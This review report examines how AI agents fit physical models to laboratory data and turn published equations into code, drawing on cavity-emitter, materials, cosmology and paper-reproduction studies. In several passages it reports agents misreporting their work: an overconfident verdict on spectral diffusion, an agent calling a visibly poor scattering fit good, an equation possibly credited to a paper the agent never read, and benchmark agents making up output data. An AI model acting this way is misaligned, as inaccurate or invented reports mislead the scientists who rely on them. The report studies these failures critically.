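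The agent's fit agrees with the measured lifetimes, so the gap between 22.8 and 26.2 probably comes from how the two analyses convert lifetimes into Purcell factors. Lee and colleagues measured a quality factor of 3,942 for this cavity, which makes κ about 2π × 123 GHz. With the agent's coupling of 2π × 2.0 GHz for the brighter emitter, the formula gives a lifetime of 1.09 nanoseconds on resonance, and the measured value is 1.08. For the dimmer emitter, the figures are 7.9 and 8.0. Lee and colleagues' conversion starts from the ratio of the fastest rate to the background rate, and its result depends on how that ratio is obtained. They used 12.2, from their fitted peaks. Their measured lifetimes give 9.7, which would lower their Purcell factor from 26 to about 21.

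In this experiment, mentioned earlier, the agent rejected models with three and four emitters despite their higher Bayesian evidence, because the extra emitters' lifetimes were shorter than the detector's response time. The higher evidence may have arisen because the extra exponentials were fitting the detector's response, and is unlikely to have come from random noise of the kind considered in the previous section. The scientists had told the agent to drop only about the first 500 picoseconds of data. The detector's response has a time constant of 370 picoseconds, so if it starts to fade where that cut begins, about a quarter of it remains afterwards. Lee and colleagues had dropped 2 nanoseconds, after which less than 1% remains.

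If that explanation is right, the agent correctly rejected a false result that its instructions had helped create. But the detector's signal would still be in the data, and the two-emitter model was fitted to the same early time bins. Refitting with a longer cut, or with a forward model that includes the detector's response, would test whether the evidence for extra emitters disappears. Kleidermacher and colleagues note that their error bars exclude uncertainty from instrument resolution.

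### One emitter in a silicon carbide resonator

The next experiment used a single silicon-vacancy centre in a silicon carbide disc, with light circulating around the rim. The agent had only one decay curve. The main question was whether the emitter and cavity were strongly coupled, meaning that the coupling strength g exceeded κ/4. A strongly coupled emitter can exchange energy with the cavity several times before the light escapes, which should make the emitted light oscillate, but the curve showed no oscillation.

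The original analysis in *Mesoscopic cavity quantum electrodynamics with phase-disordered emitters in a Kerr nonlinear resonator* (Lukin, Windt and colleagues, 2025) attributed the fading of the oscillations to spectral diffusion. In this explanation, the laser disturbs electric charges near the emitter, which shifts the emitter's frequency from one pulse to the next. The recorded curve averages over many slightly different oscillations, so they partly cancel out.

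The agent built 32 candidate models (2 × 2 × 2 × 4) by switching effects on and off. A model could have one or two optical transitions, include or omit light scattering backwards around the disc, and include or omit a dark state in which the emitter gets stuck for a while. Frequency noise had four options: none, spectral diffusion with a Gaussian spread, spectral diffusion with a Lorentzian spread, or very fast fluctuations called pure dephasing. Nearly all the models fitted the curve, so which one ranked first meant little.

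Kleidermacher and colleagues had asked the agent to devise a way of comparing the effects themselves. It paired each model containing an effect e with the model that was identical except for lacking e, and calculated

ΔAICc = AICc(without e) − AICc(with e)

A positive value means the effect improves the fit by more than the penalty for its extra parameters. The agent then averaged this difference over all the available pairs. Backscattering has up to 16 pairs, though three models failed to converge and were left out. The averages were large for the second transition and for spectral diffusion, and the agent concluded that the other effects were not needed to explain the curve.

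An average over pairs is more informative than the single best model, but it can mislead when two effects explain the same features of the data. Suppose a model with neither effect has an AICc of 1,000, either effect alone lowers it to 960, and both together give 962. Each effect lowers AICc by 40 when the other is absent and raises it by 2 when the other is present. The average improvement is 19 for each effect, so both look important, although only one is needed to fit the data.

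An effect can also score near zero because a parameter already in every model changes the curve in a similar way. Kleidermacher and colleagues explain that backscattering had little support because its influence on the curve resembles that of the detuning, the difference between the emitter's frequency and the cavity's. Every candidate has a free detuning, so adding backscattering would barely improve the fit whether or not it occurs in the disc. Lukin and colleagues included backscattering when they fitted a separate measurement of back-scattered photons from the single-emitter system. They also wrote that a correct model of photon correlations from these defects must include the dark state. Neither finding contradicts the agent's result, provided a low score is taken to mean that the effect is not needed to fit this curve, rather than that it is absent.

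The agent's top model had two transitions and Lorentzian spectral diffusion, and it gave a coupling of 171 ± 1 MHz. Across all the models with two transitions, the coupling was 173 ± 5 MHz. The two error bars answer different questions:

- The ±1 comes from the curvature of the misfit around the best fit. It shows how precisely the photon counts determine g if the top model is exactly right.
- The ±5 is the spread of best-fit values from one model to another. It shows how much g depends on which of the listed effects the model includes.

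Even the wider range covers only the models on the list, all of which shared some assumptions. The scientists had told the agent to fix the decay rates at published values and to use the same g for both transitions, so an error in either instruction would shift every model's estimate without widening the spread. Lukin and colleagues had obtained 202 MHz from the same curve, which is 31 MHz above the agent's value. That difference is 31 times the narrower error bar and about six times the wider one. Both values are still well above the threshold for strong coupling, which is about 72 MHz for the cavity loss rate that Lukin and colleagues used.

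In a follow-up, the agent compared Gaussian with Lorentzian spectral diffusion. A Gaussian spread would suggest many small disturbances from surrounding charges, and a Lorentzian one might mean fewer, larger jumps. Both models fitted the data about equally well, and Kleidermacher and colleagues conclude that a single measurement can't distinguish them.

### Many emitters and an overconfident verdict

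The last experiment used a silicon carbide disc with about ten emitters. The detectors recorded how often a clockwise photon was followed, after a delay τ, by an anticlockwise one. The experimenters repeated this measurement at 12 cavity frequencies. At some frequencies the resulting curve was lopsided, meaning that a clockwise photon followed by an anticlockwise one was less common than the reverse order. Lukin and colleagues had reproduced the lopsidedness only roughly, using four emitters and a simplified theory.

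The agent fitted the full theory with three to six emitters, using simulation code that the scientists supplied. Each emitter had its own coupling, frequency and phase, and the phase depended on the emitter's position around the rim. To guard against local optima, the agent ran at least ten optimisations per model from different starting points, and stopped only when the best third of them agreed. BIC improved from three emitters to four and again to five. The six-emitter optimisation didn't finish, and the agent concluded that the disc probably held at least five.

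The agent also removed one kind of variation at a time, for instance by giving every emitter the same frequency, and refitted the model. Each removal made the fit much worse. But the individual parameter values were less certain, because the agent found two four-emitter solutions that fitted about equally well with different values. Comparing models with different numbers of emitters might have helped to show which values to trust. The agent didn't do this, but Kleidermacher and colleagues did, and found three emitters that recurred in the three-, four- and five-emitter solutions.

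The agent reasoned less well about spectral diffusion. The scientists had prompted it to consider the effect, which they expected from earlier experiments. It added random frequency shifts to its model, averaged 200 samples for each setting, and found that every fit was worse than the one without shifts. It concluded that the data definitely did not require spectral diffusion. Kleidermacher and colleagues present this as an example of an agent being more certain than the evidence warrants. They say the agent should have tested how spectral diffusion interacts with the fixed differences between emitters.

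The verdict on spectral diffusion looks weaker still because, among the models that included it, the optimisation converged only for three emitters, and the agent's own ranking had shown that three were too few. Fitting a model with too few emitters may distort its other parameters to compensate for the missing ones, and adding a real effect to such a model can make the fit worse. The verdict is also hard to reconcile with the single-emitter analysis, where the same agent workflow found spectral diffusion essential for the same type of defect under similar laser light. The estimate of at least five emitters could also be unreliable, since it rests on models without spectral diffusion, and an extra emitter may partly mimic the missing effect.

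### What the scientists told the agent

Kleidermacher and colleagues stress that their workflow needs only one document for each experiment, but those documents contained a lot of physics and practical advice.

| Experiment | Physical information | Advice on fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Two emitters in diamond | The spectrum allows about four transitions at most; the detection band contains only C lines; every emitter has a C and a D line 800–1,000 GHz apart; exact factors for the cavity's angle | Drop the first 500 picoseconds or so; normalise the data; take γ₀ from the curves at the longest wavelengths and let it vary by at most 20%; avoid placing two emitters at the same wavelength |
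| One emitter in silicon carbide | Consider spectral diffusion, backscattering, two transitions and at least one further effect; quantum efficiencies of 0.34 and 0.64; decay rates from the literature; the same g for both transitions | Treat the laser pulse as instantaneous and fit its time; normalise the data; fit a constant background |
| Many emitters in silicon carbide | Consider differences in coupling, frequency and phase, and spectral diffusion; linewidth of 65 MHz; dephasing of 40 MHz; g no greater than 300 MHz | Use the supplied simulator; put convergence ahead of trying more models; fit the long delays first; look closely at the peak in the twelfth curve |

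Supplying this information is sensible, since any competent analyst would want it, but it changes what can be concluded about the agent from the results. In the single-emitter experiment, the two effects the agent found essential, two transitions and spectral diffusion, were both on the scientists' list. The effects it added itself, pure dephasing and the dark state, were not needed. In the diamond experiment, Kleidermacher and colleagues credit the agent with deriving an upper limit of four emitters from the spectrum, but their appendix lists a cap of about four transitions among the constraints they supplied.

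Some of the advice also came from the analyses that the agent was supposed to reproduce. Lukin and colleagues had derived a maximum linewidth of 65 MHz and a maximum dephasing rate of 39 MHz, almost exactly the values in the document for the multi-emitter experiment. The document writers knew the published answers, and some had helped to produce them. Kleidermacher is a lead author of the diamond paper, and Windt and Bello are lead authors of the silicon carbide one. They withheld some conclusions, including that one emitter dominated the diamond data, but it is hard to write advice about a dataset without drawing on what one already knows about it.

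### Could the agent have read the answers?

The agent could also have found the published analyses online. Lukin and colleagues posted their paper in April 2025 and Lee and colleagues in November 2025, both before Sonnet 4.6 came out in 2026. The agent's search tool looks for papers on the web and can download the full text of both from the preprint server that hosts them. A search for tin-vacancy centres in diamond cavities could easily return the paper by Lee and colleagues, which discusses the second emitter at length.

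Kleidermacher and colleagues don't describe blocking the agent's access to either paper or checking whether it had opened them. The agent evidently didn't just copy the published numbers, since it reported 171 MHz where Lukin and colleagues reported 202 MHz. But it could have taken a model's structure from one of the papers and fitted the values itself, and the structure matters most in a study of model discovery.

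This should be easy to check, because Kleidermacher and colleagues recorded every paper the agent accessed while planning in their reproducibility tests. They could look for the two source papers in those records and compare the plans written with and without them. A cleaner test would remove the papers from the search results or use unpublished data. Neither would fully rule out that the language model had been trained on the papers, but using unpublished data would nearly do so.

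### Thirty plans and 35 analyses

An agent can produce a different analysis each time it runs, so Kleidermacher and colleagues repeated parts of the diamond and single-emitter analyses. They had the agent write 30 research plans from the same document for each experiment. They then measured how much each pair of plans overlapped, using the F1 score:

F = 2 × (items in both plans) / (items in one plan + items in the other)

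Two plans that each list five candidate models and share three of them score 2 × 3/10, or 0.6, and identical lists score 1. Another language model extracted the items from the plans, using a fixed vocabulary that a researcher helped define. The table gives the average over all pairs for Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Fable 5, a more expensive model.

| What the plans had in common | Diamond, Sonnet 4.6 | Diamond, Fable 5 | Single emitter, Sonnet 4.6 | Single emitter, Fable 5 |
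|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate models | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Analysis methods | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Papers read | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

The agent read quite different papers from run to run but still proposed similar models, particularly for the single emitter. A likely reason is that the scientists' document named three of the effects to consider. The overlap was lower in the diamond experiment, where the document named no candidate models. Nearly all of those plans included models with one, two and three emitters, so most of the disagreement was about the less obvious candidates. Switching from Sonnet to Fable 5 made little difference to consistency. Fable 5's plans usually listed more models and fallback strategies, but rarely contained physics missing from Sonnet's plans.

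In the other test, the agent ran the analysis 35 times from one fixed plan, and the results were much closer together. The middle half of the Sonnet runs spanned less than 1.8% of the median for every parameter in the diamond data, and less than 0.06% in the single-emitter data. With Fable 5, the figures were 1.5% and 0.02%. The dimmer emitter's values in the diamond analysis tended to fall into two groups, which Kleidermacher and colleagues take as a sign that the data may support more than one model of that emitter.

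Such close agreement shows that the agent can carry out a given plan reliably, but it is poor evidence that the answer is right. The 35 runs shared the data, the scientists' advice, the plan and the code library that the agent had written beforehand. If that library had contained the exp(−t/γ) error from the first section of this report, all 35 runs could have returned the same wrong rate. For the single emitter, a spread of 0.06% corresponds to about 0.1 MHz in the coupling, which is a tenth of the statistical error and about one three-hundredth of the gap between the agent's value and the human one. The runs agree so closely because they all minimise the same function, which would have a minimum even if it contained a wrong assumption.

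The spread of the middle half also does not reflect the runs outside it. With 35 runs, about eight at each end could be far off without changing it, and some of the Sonnet runs on the single emitter did give very large values for the detuning and the spectral diffusion.

Because Kleidermacher and colleagues repeated the planning and the analysis separately, their results don't show how much the final answer would vary if each run wrote its own plan and code. A scientist who uses the agent once gets both sources of variation together. Carrying out all 30 plans would measure the combined variation. The section on audits and repeated runs covers such studies in other fields. They also left the optional follow-up stage and the multi-emitter experiment, which produced the overconfident verdict, out of the repeated runs.

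### An adsorption model after failed trials

The preprint *Data to Physics in Minutes* (2025) reports that a chemistry group spent months trying and failing to explain how carboxylic acids compete for places on metal–organic layers, which are very thin sheets of metal clusters joined by organic molecules. The group then gave an agent, OpenAI's o3, the data and a short statement of the problem. The agent proposed a model, derived the equations, wrote the fitting code, revised its assumptions and arrived at a three-parameter model that matched the data for more than a dozen molecules. The group later published the work in a journal as *From Data to Physics* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025).

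The agent's model builds on a standard equation for competitive adsorption named after Irving Langmuir. If acids A and B compete for identical sites, the share of sites that A occupies is

θ_A = K_A c_A / (1 + K_A c_A + K_B c_B)

where c is the concentration of each acid and K measures how strongly it binds. When K_A c_A and K_B c_B both equal 1, each acid holds a third of the sites and a third stay empty. The agent's model also allows for the fact that some sites are hard to reach.

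Accessibility makes physical sense, but it can be hard to distinguish from weak binding. In a simplified model, a single acid with binding constant K reaches only a fraction s of the sites, and its coverage at low concentration c is about sKc. Low-concentration measurements therefore determine only the product sK, so an acid that binds to half the sites looks the same as one that binds half as strongly to all of them. To separate the two, an experimenter has to raise the concentration until the coverage levels off at s.

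How strongly the match supports the model also depends on whether all 12 molecules share the same three parameter values. Shared values would make the match strong evidence, but fitting them separately for each molecule would give the model 36 adjustable parameters, and a good fit would then mean much less.

The preprint's supplement covers the experimental details and failed fitting trials. Few accounts of a successful fit include the failures. Here the failures matter because the agent reached its final model by revising earlier ones in light of the same data, and a fit found after 20 attempts is weaker evidence than the same fit found on the first. Dai and colleagues call the resulting model quantitatively robust. A convincing test of this would be to use the model to predict the adsorption of new acids before measuring it, since the agent couldn't have adjusted its assumptions to suit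 those results.

### Two fits by SasAgent

Ding and Do demonstrated their scattering agent on two samples, and the user chose the physical model for both. For particles suspended in heavy water, the user asked for a sphere model, and the agent found a diameter of 115.66 nanometres, close to the published value of 115. This agreement is useful support, but it mostly shows that the agent can operate the fitting software once someone has chosen the model. The user also had to guess how strongly the particles scatter neutrons. Ding and Do point out that this guess makes the fitted overall scale uninformative, so the fit can't show how concentrated the particles are.

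The polymer fit described earlier, which the agent called good, looks worse when its whole output is laid out:

| Parameter | Fitted value | Reported uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 100.0 Å | 0.0002 Å |
| Kuhn length (a measure of stiffness) | 7.8 Å | 17.7 Å |
| Radius | 7.6 Å | 144 Å |
| Scale | 0.010 | 1.26 |
| Background | 0.0027 | 0.0112 |

Four of the five fitted values have uncertainties larger than the values themselves. The fifth, the length, has an uncertainty of two parts in a million, although it never moved from the user's rough guess of "about 100". The fitted values also imply a chain about 15 ångströms thick that bends roughly every 8 ångströms, which is an odd shape for something modelled as a flexible cylinder. These reasons to doubt the result were all in the agent's own output, but the agent called the fit good and cited only the R² and the reduced chi-squared.

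Ding and Do knew from their earlier research on this polymer that it needs a more specific model. A user without that background would have had to rely on the agent's claim that the fit was good.

### The limits of individual cases

The conclusion about spectral diffusion shows that an agent with a structured workflow, a literature search and automatic checks can still overstate its evidence. Three cavity experiments are too few to estimate how often this happens. Even if they were a random sample of laboratory problems, one overstated conclusion in three would be compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 91%.

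These case reports are not a random sample. Kleidermacher and colleagues chose experiments that people had already managed to analyse, and Dai and colleagues wrote about a puzzle that the agent appeared to solve. A group whose agent made no progress would have had less reason to publish, so the published successes may come from a much larger number of attempts.

These experiments also had no known answer. When the agent finds a coupling of 171 MHz and the human analysts find 202 MHz, either or both could be wrong. Agreement is only slightly easier to interpret, because the agent and the analysts used the same data and many of the same assumptions. Nobody ran the cavity analyses without the scientists' advice, so readers of the reports can't separate the agent's contribution from theirs. Resolving both problems would take trials in which researchers know the correct answer beforehand and vary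 what they tell the agent.

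## Tests of finding and transcribing equations from the literature

Researchers can check an agent's version of a published equation against the source. The agent may have chosen a law that doesn't apply to the sample, dropped a term, misinterpreted a symbol, used the wrong units, or applied the equation outside the range where it holds. Fitting the data exposes only some of these mistakes, because the fitted parameters can shift to compensate for the rest.

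Alfred and Sundararaghavan tested agents on four relationships from materials science, ranging from a textbook law to one that nobody has published. The agents ran on GPT-4 and GPT-5, which are old by late 2026, so the results are more useful for showing how retrieval fails than for estimating how often it fails today. In the example prompt, the researchers also named the law to fit, so the agent didn't have to work out which law applies, the hardest step for a scientist with an unexplained curve.

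### Hall–Petch and a mislabelled unit

The Hall–Petch law says that metals with smaller crystal grains are stronger:

σ_y = σ₀ + k d^(−1/2)

Here σ_y is the yield strength (the stress at which the metal starts to deform permanently), d is the grain size, and σ₀ and k are fitted constants. Both agents recalled the law correctly and fitted it to 13 measurements of a magnesium alloy, with an R² of 0.95. They reported σ₀ = 38.46 MPa and k = 9.48 MPa·µm^½.

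The reported constants can't describe the data in the units given. The measurements come from *Influence of grain size on the compressive deformation of wrought Mg-3Al-1Zn* (Barnett, Keshavarz and colleagues, 2004), whose samples had grains of 3 to 23 micrometres. For such grains, the constants predict strengths of only 40 to 44 MPa, but the strengths in the agent's log run from 97 to 202 MPa. With grain sizes in millimetres, the same constants predict 101 to 212 MPa, which matches the data well.

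The log also suggests that the grain sizes were in millimetres but were labelled as micrometres. The tool that loaded the file printed a range of 0.00 to 0.02 micrometres, although 0.02 millimetres would be about right for the largest grains. Converting k from millimetres to micrometres multiplies it by √1000 and gives about 300 MPa·µm^½. *Hall-Petch relationship in Mg alloys*, a review by Yu, Xin and colleagues (2018), lists a value of 291 for extruded samples of this alloy, tested in compression, with the same range of grain sizes. The agents' number for k was therefore sound, but the unit printed with it makes k too small by a factor of 32.

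No measure of fit could have revealed the error in the unit label, because multiplying every grain size by a constant c multiplies the best k by √c and leaves the curve, the residuals and R² unchanged. The label may have come from whoever wrote the loading tool, but GPT-5 repeated it when listing the units of its equation and didn't question grain sizes that were 1,000 times too small in those units. Alfred and Sundararaghavan credit GPT-5 with better numerical intuition than GPT-4 because it started the search at k = 10 instead of 0.05, but a good guess in the labelled units would have been about 300.

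Another agent that took this k from the paper as prior knowledge and used it with grain sizes in micrometres would predict less than half the real strength.

### Where a law applies

Even with the right units, a value of k holds only under certain conditions. For this alloy, Yu and colleagues list values from 119 to 472 MPa·µm^½, which vary with processing and loading. For rolled samples with grains of 13 to 43 micrometres, they give 207 in tension and 472 in compression. An agent that recalls the Hall–Petch law correctly could still get k wrong by a factor of two by taking it from the wrong kind of test.

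The deformation mechanism can change too. Barnett and colleagues found that at lower temperatures the alloy deformed mainly by twinning, in which part of a crystal flips into a mirror-image orientation. At higher temperatures it deformed mainly by slip, in which layers of atoms slide past one another. At intermediate temperatures, the change between the two depended on grain size. A single straight line fitted to such data would combine two processes, each with its own k.

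The second materials case, the Paris law, tested range of validity more directly. It describes how fast a crack grows in metal under repeated loading:

da/dN = C(ΔK)^m

The left side is the crack's growth per loading cycle, ΔK measures how much the stress at the crack's tip varies during each cycle, and C and m are constants. The law holds only for the middle stage of growth, so the agents had to leave out the data for very slow and very fast growth before fitting. Both agents kept 29 of 40 points and found m = 3.2583, with an R² of 0.9963 on logarithmic axes.

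Alfred and Sundararaghavan conclude that the agents recognised the need to isolate this region, but they had given the agents a tool called auto_select_region, which looked for slopes between 2 and 4. The test shows that the agents knew when to call the tool, but not whether they would have trimmed the data without it.

The optimiser may also have stopped too soon. It changed C by 8% but left m at its starting value to all five figures. That value came from a straight-line fit to the logarithms, which gives slow and fast cracks equal weight. The final fit used the raw growth rates, so the fastest cracks should have dominated it, and the two methods would rarely agree so closely. Because the growth rates are so small in metres, the squared residuals added up to only about 10⁻¹⁴, and an optimiser with default settings can stop before it has converged when the sum is that small.

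### Kuhn's equation and the missing term

Kuhn's equation is more specialised. It gives the energy gap of a chain-like molecule, which is the energy difference between the highest state that electrons occupy and the lowest empty one:

ΔE = (h²/8mL²)(N + 1) + V₀(1 − 1/N)

N is the number of electrons free to spread along the molecule, L is the length of their path, h is Planck's constant and m is the electron's mass. The only fitted parameter is V₀, the gap of an infinitely long chain.

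The data came from *Computational study of optical absorption spectra of helicenes* (Sundararaghavan, Varshney and Simone, 2023). Helicenes are spiral molecules made of n benzene rings, with N = 4n + 2. Alfred and Sundararaghavan used molecules with 6 to 16 rings. They asked each agent to recall the equation from memory and to extract it from the 2023 paper in a separate task. In their results table, E₁ is h²/8mL².

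| Agent and source | Formula | V₀ (hartree) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, memory | E₁N + V₀ | 0.058785 | 0.9764 |
| GPT-5, memory | E₁(N + 1) + V₀ | 0.058098 | 0.9712 |
| GPT-4, paper | E₁(N + 1) + V₀ | 0.058785 | 0.9764 |
| GPT-5, paper | E₁(N + 1) + V₀(1 − 1/N) | 0.059506 | 0.9770 |

Only GPT-5 with access to the paper produced the complete equation, yet every version has an R² above 0.97. Alfred and Sundararaghavan conclude that a good fit can't show whether an equation is complete. Their conclusion is right, but some of the numbers they base it on need correcting.

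The missing factor, 1 − 1/N, is reported to alter its term by up to 16% for the smallest molecule, but that figure comes from using the number of rings, 6, in place of N. N is an electron count, which is 26 for the smallest molecule, so the factor changes V₀ by less than 4% there and by only 1.5% for the largest. The fitted values are consistent with N = 4n + 2, so the mistake seems to affect only the discussion. An agent could copy every symbol correctly and still make the same mistake in its code by taking N to be the number of rings.

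Their comparison of 0.9770 with 0.9764 also understates the effect of the missing factor. The value 0.9764 belongs to GPT-4's recalled formula, which contains a further mistake, N instead of N + 1. The two mistakes almost cancel:

1. Leaving out 1 − 1/N raises the predicted gap by V₀/N. This is 0.0023 hartree for the shortest helicene and 0.0009 for the longest.
2. Writing N instead of N + 1 lowers the predicted gap by h²/8mL², which is 0.0016 hartree for the shortest and 0.0003 for the longest.
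3. Together, the mistakes raise the gap by 0.0006 to 0.0008 hartree for every molecule. A slightly smaller V₀ absorbs a nearly constant shift like this.

The formula with two mistakes therefore fits better than the formula missing only the factor, whose R² is 0.9712. The typical residual is also smaller with both mistakes (0.0303 electronvolts) than with only the factor missing (0.0334), and it is 0.0299 for the complete equation. The gaps come from quantum-mechanical calculations, so they contain little random noise, and residuals of this size mostly reflect what even the complete equation leaves out.

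The table also gives different values of V₀ for two identical formulas, the one GPT-4 took from the paper and the one GPT-5 wrote from memory. Fitting them to the same data should give the same V₀, because least squares has only one solution when the single parameter enters linearly. GPT-4's value is the same as in its earlier fit, to the last digit. It exceeds GPT-5's by 0.0007 hartree, which is about the average of h²/8mL² over these molecules and so matches the effect of using N instead of N + 1. Either GPT-4's agent refitted its old formula, or someone copied the old result into the new row.

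The missing factor would matter more outside this dataset. With GPT-5's fitted values, the complete and incomplete equations differ by 0.23 electronvolts for benzene, a single ring with N = 6. This is nearly eight times the typical residual. Checking the equation only on long helicenes would not reveal this difference.

### When the agent can't read the paper

The extraction task also tested how the agents handled a failed tool. When GPT-5's agent tried to read the PDF, the tool returned a single character. The agent noted that extraction had failed and got the complete equation from a web version of the paper.

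The GPT-4 agent continued after its extraction failed. Alfred and Sundararaghavan say in one passage that it treated the error message as valid output, and in another that it extracted most of the equation from the paper. An error message is unlikely to contain most of Kuhn's equation. GPT-4 may instead have produced the formula from its training, since GPT-5 produced exactly the same incomplete version without any paper. If so, the agent's report attributed an equation to the literature that the agent had not found there. Storing the source passage for each equation would let readers detect this.

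Partial failures are harder to notice than a file with one character in it. Consider a formula from Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *ReplicationBench*, a set of astrophysics papers for agents to reproduce. One task involves simulated gravity, with a force that weakens smoothly when particles are closer than a distance ε:

F(r) = [10 − 15(r/ε) + 6(r/ε)²] r/ε³

At distances larger than ε, the force is 1/r². The two expressions agree at r = ε, because 10 − 15 + 6 = 1. If a PDF reader turned the minus sign into a plus, the bracket would equal 31 there, and the force would drop 31-fold as two particles moved just beyond ε. The damaged formula would still run as code, but an agent that compared the two expressions at r = ε would find the error without any data.

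A citation can also lead to the wrong paper. Alfred and Sundararaghavan describe LLM-SRBench, a benchmark of 239 equation-discovery problems, but cite an earlier paper about a method called LLM-SR. A human reader would probably spot the mismatch from the titles, but an agent following the reference might extract a result from the wrong paper, or cite that paper without opening it.

### From a paper to working code

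Transcribing every symbol correctly is sometimes not enough, as a test in cosmology shows. In *An LLM-driven framework for cosmological model-building and exploration*, Mudur, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues (2025) asked Claude Code, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, to add dark energy models to CLASS. CLASS is a program of more than 43,000 lines that calculates how the universe evolves. They blocked the agent's web access and compared its results with those of existing implementations.

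One of the models, thawing quintessence, describes dark energy that behaved like a constant in the early universe and has begun to change recently. Its central equation is

w(z) = (Δw/2)[1 − tanh((z − z_c)/Δz)] − 1

where w is the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its density and z is redshift, which increases as one looks further back in time. The other symbols set the size, timing and duration of the change. The agent implemented this model once from a description that the researchers had written and once from the research paper that proposed it.

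| Result | From the researchers' description | From the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error in dark-energy density | 0.00002% | 24.8% |
| Largest error in the clustering of matter | 0.01% | 10% |
| Log-likelihood of the best fit | 830 | 830 |
| Best-fit expansion rate today (km/s/Mpc) | 67.19 | 68.61 |

The paper version ran and showed the right qualitative behaviour. Mudur and colleagues trace part of its error to a step that the agent left out. To get from w to the density of dark energy ρ, a program has to evaluate an integral:

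ρ(a) = ρ₀ exp[3 ∫ₐ¹ (1 + w) da′/a′]

where a is the size of the universe relative to today. CLASS's existing code for this step doesn't suit the new model, so the agent needed to replace it with a numerical integral. The researchers' description included that instruction. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of reading a paper instead of a summary, because the summary also contained advice from people who knew what a working implementation required.

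The log-likelihoods were identical, so the observations couldn't reveal a 25% error in the dark-energy density. Cosmologists are trying to explain why measurements of nearby supernovae give a faster expansion rate than the early universe implies. The faulty code reduced that disagreement from 4.73 standard errors to 3.57, which a researcher might have mistaken for progress.

The code error may not account for the whole change in expansion rate. The optimiser also seems to have stopped short of the best fit in both versions, and where it stopped could have affected the rate. Thawing quintessence becomes the standard cosmological model when Δw is zero, so its best fit can't be worse than the standard model's, yet both versions scored below the standard model's log-likelihood of 831.

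The other model, early dark energy, was harder because the agent struggled to convert between particle-physics units and those of CLASS. Mudur and colleagues therefore wrote the exact conversion factors into their description. Even then, its results were off by up to 2.6% for the dark-energy density and up to 12% for the clustering of matter. They report one result for each condition, which is too few to estimate how often such errors occur.

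*LLM Agents for Literature to Code Conversion* describes a system that extracts mathematical models of heat exchangers from papers and converts them into programs. In experiments on 115 articles, it substantially outperformed an earlier system that didn't use agents. This comparison doesn't show how many of the programs contain the right equations, which an engineer would also need to know.

Checking the equations is difficult when the original researchers haven't released their code. *RESCORE* (2026) describes agents that rebuild simulations from control engineering papers. The prompt requires the agent to transcribe every equation exactly and define every symbol, and red boxes on the page mark the important equations. Most of the papers had no reference code, so the evaluation relied on ratings by people and language models. A rater comparing plots might well have passed the faulty quintessence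 code, since its qualitative behaviour was correct.

In *PTagent*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) present a tool that builds models of phase transitions in the early universe, when the properties of space may have changed abruptly. A language model reads the source paper, organises its equations and lists any physical choices the paper leaves open. After someone has reviewed and approved this specification, conventional software does the calculations and generates the numerical code. This reduces the risk of coding errors and gives the reviewer a short document to compare with the source paper, but the reviewer still has to notice if an equation is missing a factor such as 1 − 1/N.

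### When there is no published equation

In the last materials case, Alfred and Sundararaghavan gave the agents Kuhn's equation and asked them to extend it to stretched and compressed helicenes, for which no standard equation exists. Both agents produced different formulas from run to run and sometimes none at all.

One formula from GPT-5, shown as representative, multiplies V₀ by 1 + γ, where

γ(ε) = 2.5ε(1 − ε/0.25)

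and ε is the strain, positive for stretching. In the data, the energy gap is largest at 25% stretching, which is presumably why 0.25 appears in the formula. But γ peaks at 12.5% and returns to zero at 25%. Since the formula's other term shrinks with stretching, the predicted gap at 25% is smaller than that of the unstretched molecule. At 100% stretching, which Sundararaghavan and colleagues also simulated, γ is −7.5 and the predicted gap is about −10 electronvolts, although this gap can't be negative. Substituting two strains into the formula is enough to rule it out as printed. Alfred and Sundararaghavan themselves class it as pure fabrication.

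Mudur and colleagues also asked their agent to invent new models of dark energy. Two of four attempts produced working code, one for a form of early dark energy and one for oscillating dark energy. Both models had lower log-likelihoods than the standard model (828 against 831) despite their extra parameters, although the abstract describes the agent's fit as comparable. The new models' BIC scores were worse by 36 and 28, which is strong evidence against them. Mudur and colleagues note that the formulas are empirical and unrelated to the properties of any physical field. The formulas describe a curve, so they don't meet this report's definition of a physical model.

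### Reproducing whole papers

Benchmarks that ask agents to reproduce a paper's results cover many more cases, though they mix errors in equations with every other kind. Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *PRBench*, chose 30 computational physics papers that experts had already reproduced. Each agent received the paper and a list of required outputs, and had to write the code from scratch. Another agent then marked the work, using reference results and a scoring guide from the experts:

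S = 0.05 S_method + 0.30 S_code + 0.60 S_data + 0.05 S_complete

The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 34% overall. It scored 78% for identifying the paper's formulas and methods, 43% for implementing them correctly and 21% for matching the numerical results. The same language model in a different agent program scored 28.5% overall, so the surrounding software also affects performance. No agent scored above 90% in all four categories on any paper.

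The drop from 78% to 43% suggests that agents lose more accuracy in coding the method than in identifying it. The cosmology agent made a coding error of this kind when it left out the integral. Qiu and colleagues also found agents that coded formulas incorrectly, couldn't debug their simulations, or made up output data to satisfy the required format. In a curve-fitting report, an agent that made up data could list parameter values that no optimiser produced.

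Ye and colleagues divided 20 astrophysics papers into 111 tasks, most of them written by one of the paper's authors. They removed the answers from the text and counted a task as correct only if every number fell within a tolerance set by the author. One of the simplest tasks is to count the stars in a catalogue that meet four conditions, and the answer is 864,268. An agent that misreads one of those conditions will get the wrong sample, even if the rest of its analysis is correct.

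The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 22%, although the abstract puts the best score under 20%. Each agent had three attempts at every paper, and its best attempt scored much higher than its average. Ye and colleagues conclude that the models can replicate many of the results, but not reliably. That is a particular problem for a scientist who runs an agent once on a new question and has no answer key for picking the best attempt.

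These scores probably understate what agents can do at the end of 2026, because the models tested are no longer current. Hans and Bilionis (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about scientific machine learning in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*. Newer benchmarks also cover more research. *PhysMaster* (2025) introduces one based on 100 papers from *Physical Review Letters*, and *FrontierPhysics* (2026) evaluates agents on physics research from start to finish.

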